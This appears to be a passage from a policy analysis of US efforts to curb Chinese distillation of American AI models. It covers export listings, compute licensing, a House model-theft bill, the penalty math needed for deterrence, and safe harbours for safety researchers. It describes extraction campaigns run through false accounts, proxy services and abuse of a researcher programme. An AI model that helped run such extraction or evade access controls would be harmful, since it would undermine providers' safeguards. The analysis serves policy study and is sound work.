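The US government also doesn't appear to have sanctioned any company for distillation. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In November it listed Apex, a Singapore unit of Alibaba, but over ties to a company called Megaspeed and the alleged diversion of restricted chips. Alibaba denies that Apex diverted any chips and will contest the listing, according to *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026).

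A broader measure took effect on 19 November, when the Commerce Department began requiring licences meant to restrict Chinese companies' use of large amounts of advanced American computing power in data centres outside China. The companies had been using such centres to run work on Nvidia's chips without importing them. The rule applies whether or not a company distils anyone's model.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because American developers' safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to one person familiar with the matter. The new rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. These accounts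 come from anonymous sources, and a company may prefer to blame outside obstacles for a late product. If the Z.AI account is right, developers' own defences helped delay a model before the government had punished anybody for distillation.

### The July talks

American Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026 and warned that some of the collection of model outputs could amount to intellectual property theft. An American official quoted by AsiaOne said the Chinese side replied that distillation is a standard technique. That official is the only public source for the reply, and neither government has published its own account.

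The Chinese officials were right that the technique is standard. The two governments disagree about whether collecting answers through false accounts is theft, but they might reach a limited agreement on such accounts. China could prosecute people who sell accounts opened with stolen credit cards, and doing so would not require it to admit that its companies' models are copies.

How much China would lose by agreeing to curb distillation depends on how much its companies rely on it. An American official said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If Washington is right, China would lose a lot under an effective agreement, which makes such an agreement less likely.

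### What a penalty would have to cost

A company considers a distillation campaign worthwhile if the benefit, B, exceeds the cost, C. A penalty F that it expects to suffer with probability q will deter it only if

q × F > B − C

Suppose a distillation campaign is worth $100 million to a laboratory and costs $10 million. If the government penalises one distiller in five, the penalty must exceed $450 million to deter the laboratory, but if it penalises four in five, the threshold falls to $112.5 million. Nobody outside the companies knows the real figures. The House bill's assessment might help, because Just Security expects it to show how central distillation is to each laboratory's work.

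A penalty also deters distillation only if it depends on whether the company distils. If a company loses access to chips either way, the penalty gives it no reason to stop. The company may distil more, because copied answers are worth more to a developer with little computing power. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because the result of one expensive query can be used repeatedly. The November rule may therefore slow Chinese developers while increasing their incentive to distil.

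Zhipu (Z.AI) shows the limits of the Entity List. The Commerce Department listed it in January 2025 for helping to modernise the Chinese military, and Anthropic later accused it of trying to distil Claude Fable 5. By then, the threat of listing could no longer deter it. Listed companies can also set up new subsidiaries, and the risk intelligence company Kharon found that some Chinese firms had done so within weeks. The Commerce Department had a rule that automatically covered majority-owned subsidiaries, but suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce. The House bill would let officials list these subsidiaries too.

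Just Security therefore recommends raising the pressure in stages and stating what a company must do to have it lifted. The first stage would put laboratories on the Entity List. The second would stop American cloud companies from selling listed laboratories the computing power to train models, and block the property of individual executives, researchers and proxy operators. The last would block the laboratories' own property and threaten foreign companies that do business with them. At each stage, a laboratory would have something to gain by stopping, if it believed the government would carry out its threats and keep its promises. The June decision to hold back the listings gave laboratories reason to doubt the threats.

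The targets also differ in how much they have to lose. Alibaba has shareholders and customers around the world, so blocking its property would hurt it far more than it would hurt a laboratory that operates almost entirely in China. The move would also hurt American companies that use Alibaba's services or have built products on its models, and China could retaliate by restricting rare earth exports.

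Proxy services are smaller and easier to replace. Under the House bill, officials could sanction foreign services that knowingly give banned users access. They could not sanction a service merely for helping people in China reach the open internet. A sanctioned operator can return under another name, as its customers already do. Penalties might still raise the price of access, and some operators are in countries whose governments would cooperate with the United States.

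American cloud companies have to obey American law, so the government can make them check who rents their computers and who buys models through them. These checks burden the companies, which may have done nothing wrong, and all the customers they have to check. Foreign cloud companies would have to choose between serving listed laboratories and selling in the American market, and most would probably choose the American market.

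### How the bill could affect testers

Safety researchers and benchmarkers seldom train a competing model, so a good definition of extraction should exclude them. The House bill, as Huizenga introduced it, covers unauthorised extraction of a closed model's abilities "to replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The definition applies only if the querying also evades access controls, uses false or unauthorised credentials, or breaks terms that specifically ban such use. A university that only publishes test scores would therefore not be covered.

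Officials can infer the purpose of queries from their volume, coordination and timing, their concentration on particular abilities, and the use of several accounts. Khilar's honest benchmark groups would show several of these signs. A company that tests a competitor's model just before releasing its own would also show the timing sign. If it then fixed the weaknesses that the comparison revealed, a strict official could say that it had used the competitor's model to improve its own.

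The bill exempts work that the model's owner permits. This protects researchers the owner favors, but the owner's critics are covered only if its terms of service allow their work.

The sanctions apply only to foreigners, but they aren't limited to China or Russia. Any foreign person who carries out a model extraction attack counts as an "entity of concern", and the version filed in June kept that clause. A Canadian university that distilled Claude for a paper, against Anthropic's terms, could count as one. The State Department is very unlikely to put it on a public list with DeepSeek, but the university's lawyers might still refuse to approve the project.

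*How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026) proposes a narrower definition that requires both intentional account fraud and a systematic effort to extract a model's abilities. This would protect academics who register under their own names. It would miss a distiller who registered under its own name, but the provider could close that distiller's accounts. Maldonado also wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence against everyone it names. The inconsistent dates in the September advisory are a good argument for this, because an organisation can't correct an error in evidence it never sees.

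### Legal protection and access

Maldonado's article also calls for explicit safe harbours, or legal exemptions, for academic research, open-source development and legitimate security testing. Computer-misuse law offers a partial precedent. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account.

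In 2024 Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed that AI companies voluntarily promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and follow rules on reporting what they find. Companies would also promise not to suspend those people's accounts, and could let universities or other trusted organisations decide who qualifies.

A legal exemption for researchers would mainly help people whom the courts can reach. Adversaries could pose as researchers to claim it, as APT31 has already tried to do to get help from Gemini, and distillers have exploited Anthropic's programme for security researchers. But legal protection alone would help them little, because a distiller in China already has little to fear from an American lawsuit, and a court could still examine whether a defendant's research was real.

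The objection that impostors could pose as researchers is stronger against protection from account bans, but limits on volume would reduce the risk. If a provider exempted each approved project from automatic bans for 20,000 queries, a researcher could run a 1,000-question benchmark twenty times. An impostor would need eight approved projects to collect as many answers as DeepSeek allegedly did, and 650 to match the 13 million alleged for MiniMax. If a university had to vouch for each project, it would probably notice long before the total reached 650.

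Such a limit does little against someone looking for weaknesses, who may need only a few hundred queries. It would therefore be sensible to treat ordinary access differently from special access. A light check is enough for a researcher who only wants to query a public model without being banned, because this gives them nothing a customer doesn't already have. Raw reasoning traces or a model with weakened safeguards are much more valuable to an impostor, so they justify checks on the person, the institution and what happens to the results.

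Registration can also spoil the research. A provider that knows which accounts belong to evaluators could give them better answers than its customers get, or train its model on their questions. An independent organisation could hold the list of names instead, and confirm that an account belongs to an approved project after the provider flags it. The provider would then learn about the evaluation only when it was about to act against the account.

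Rival companies are the hardest evaluators to accommodate, since they have the skill and the motive to train on the answers they collect. A safe harbour could require them to use the answers only for testing, keep records and accept an audit. An American or European company with a reputation and assets to lose might well comply. An audit would be much harder to enforce against a company in China, so a provider would have good reason to refuse such companies special access. That would also shut out honest Chinese evaluators.
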